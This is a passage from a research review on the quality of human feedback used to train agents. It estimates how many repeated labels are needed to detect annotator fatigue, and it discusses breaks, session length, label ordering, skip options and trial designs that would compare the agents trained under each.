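The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The next table starts from the 76% that Yu and colleagues found for good/bad labels and uses the earlier formula to convert self-agreement into flip rates.

| Fall in self-agreement | Rise in flip rate | Repeats needed in each half |
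|---|---|---|
| 76% to 71% | 14% to 18% | 1,220 |
| 76% to 66% | 14% to 22% | 320 |
| 76% to 56% | 14% to 33% | 85 |

Detecting a fall of ten points takes about 640 repeats in total. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, that is 46 minutes of extra ratings or 74 minutes of extra comparisons. If 32 people share the repeats, each does 20, which takes less than a minute and a half for ratings. This is little extra work for a large annotation project, but it would be a large addition to a study like R4's, which collected about 1,300 ratings in all. The formula also treats repeats as independent. People probably tire at different rates, so 20 repeats from each of 32 people are more informative about trainers in general than 320 from each of two.

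Repeating a recording works only if people don't recognise it. Where left and right don't matter, a researcher could disguise the repeat by mirroring it, as Cederborg and colleagues did with their Pac-Man videos.

### Breaks, shorter sessions, order and skipping

Shorter sessions could yield more information per label if trainers make more errors as they tire. If the flip rate rose from 14% to 22% halfway through a session, each label in the second half would provide about 0.25 bits of information instead of 0.42. Having a fresh person label the second half would provide about 26% more information from the same total number of labels, though someone would have to brief that person. There would be no gain if the first person was still improving with practice, as people correcting the robot arm were.

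Evidence that breaks restore accuracy comes mainly from other kinds of work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 radiology reports by trainee doctors. Over the working day, the trainees' drafts became less similar to the final versions that senior staff had checked. Similarity partly recovered around lunchtime, but less so towards the end of the week, which suggests that a short break may not be enough after several days of work. However, the cases may have differed by time of day, and similarity between reports is not the same as accuracy.

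A designer could get some of the benefit of random order in live training by saving some early clips and mixing them with recent ones in each batch of questions. A skip option would keep guesses out of the data, but the program should record which questions people skipped.

No trial reported for the methods above randomly assigned people to different breaks, session lengths or skip options and then compared the agents they trained. The closest is Cederborg and colleagues' experiment with instructions, in which telling people that silence meant approval lowered the agents' scores. A trial would need to compare the agents' performance and not only the amount of feedback, because more feedback did not produce better agents in Li and colleagues' Tetris experiment.

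In a direct trial, people would label the same clips in either one long session or several short ones. The researchers would then train a separate agent on each person's labels, as Yu and colleagues did to test STEADY, their filter for personal rating scales. They would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' agents.
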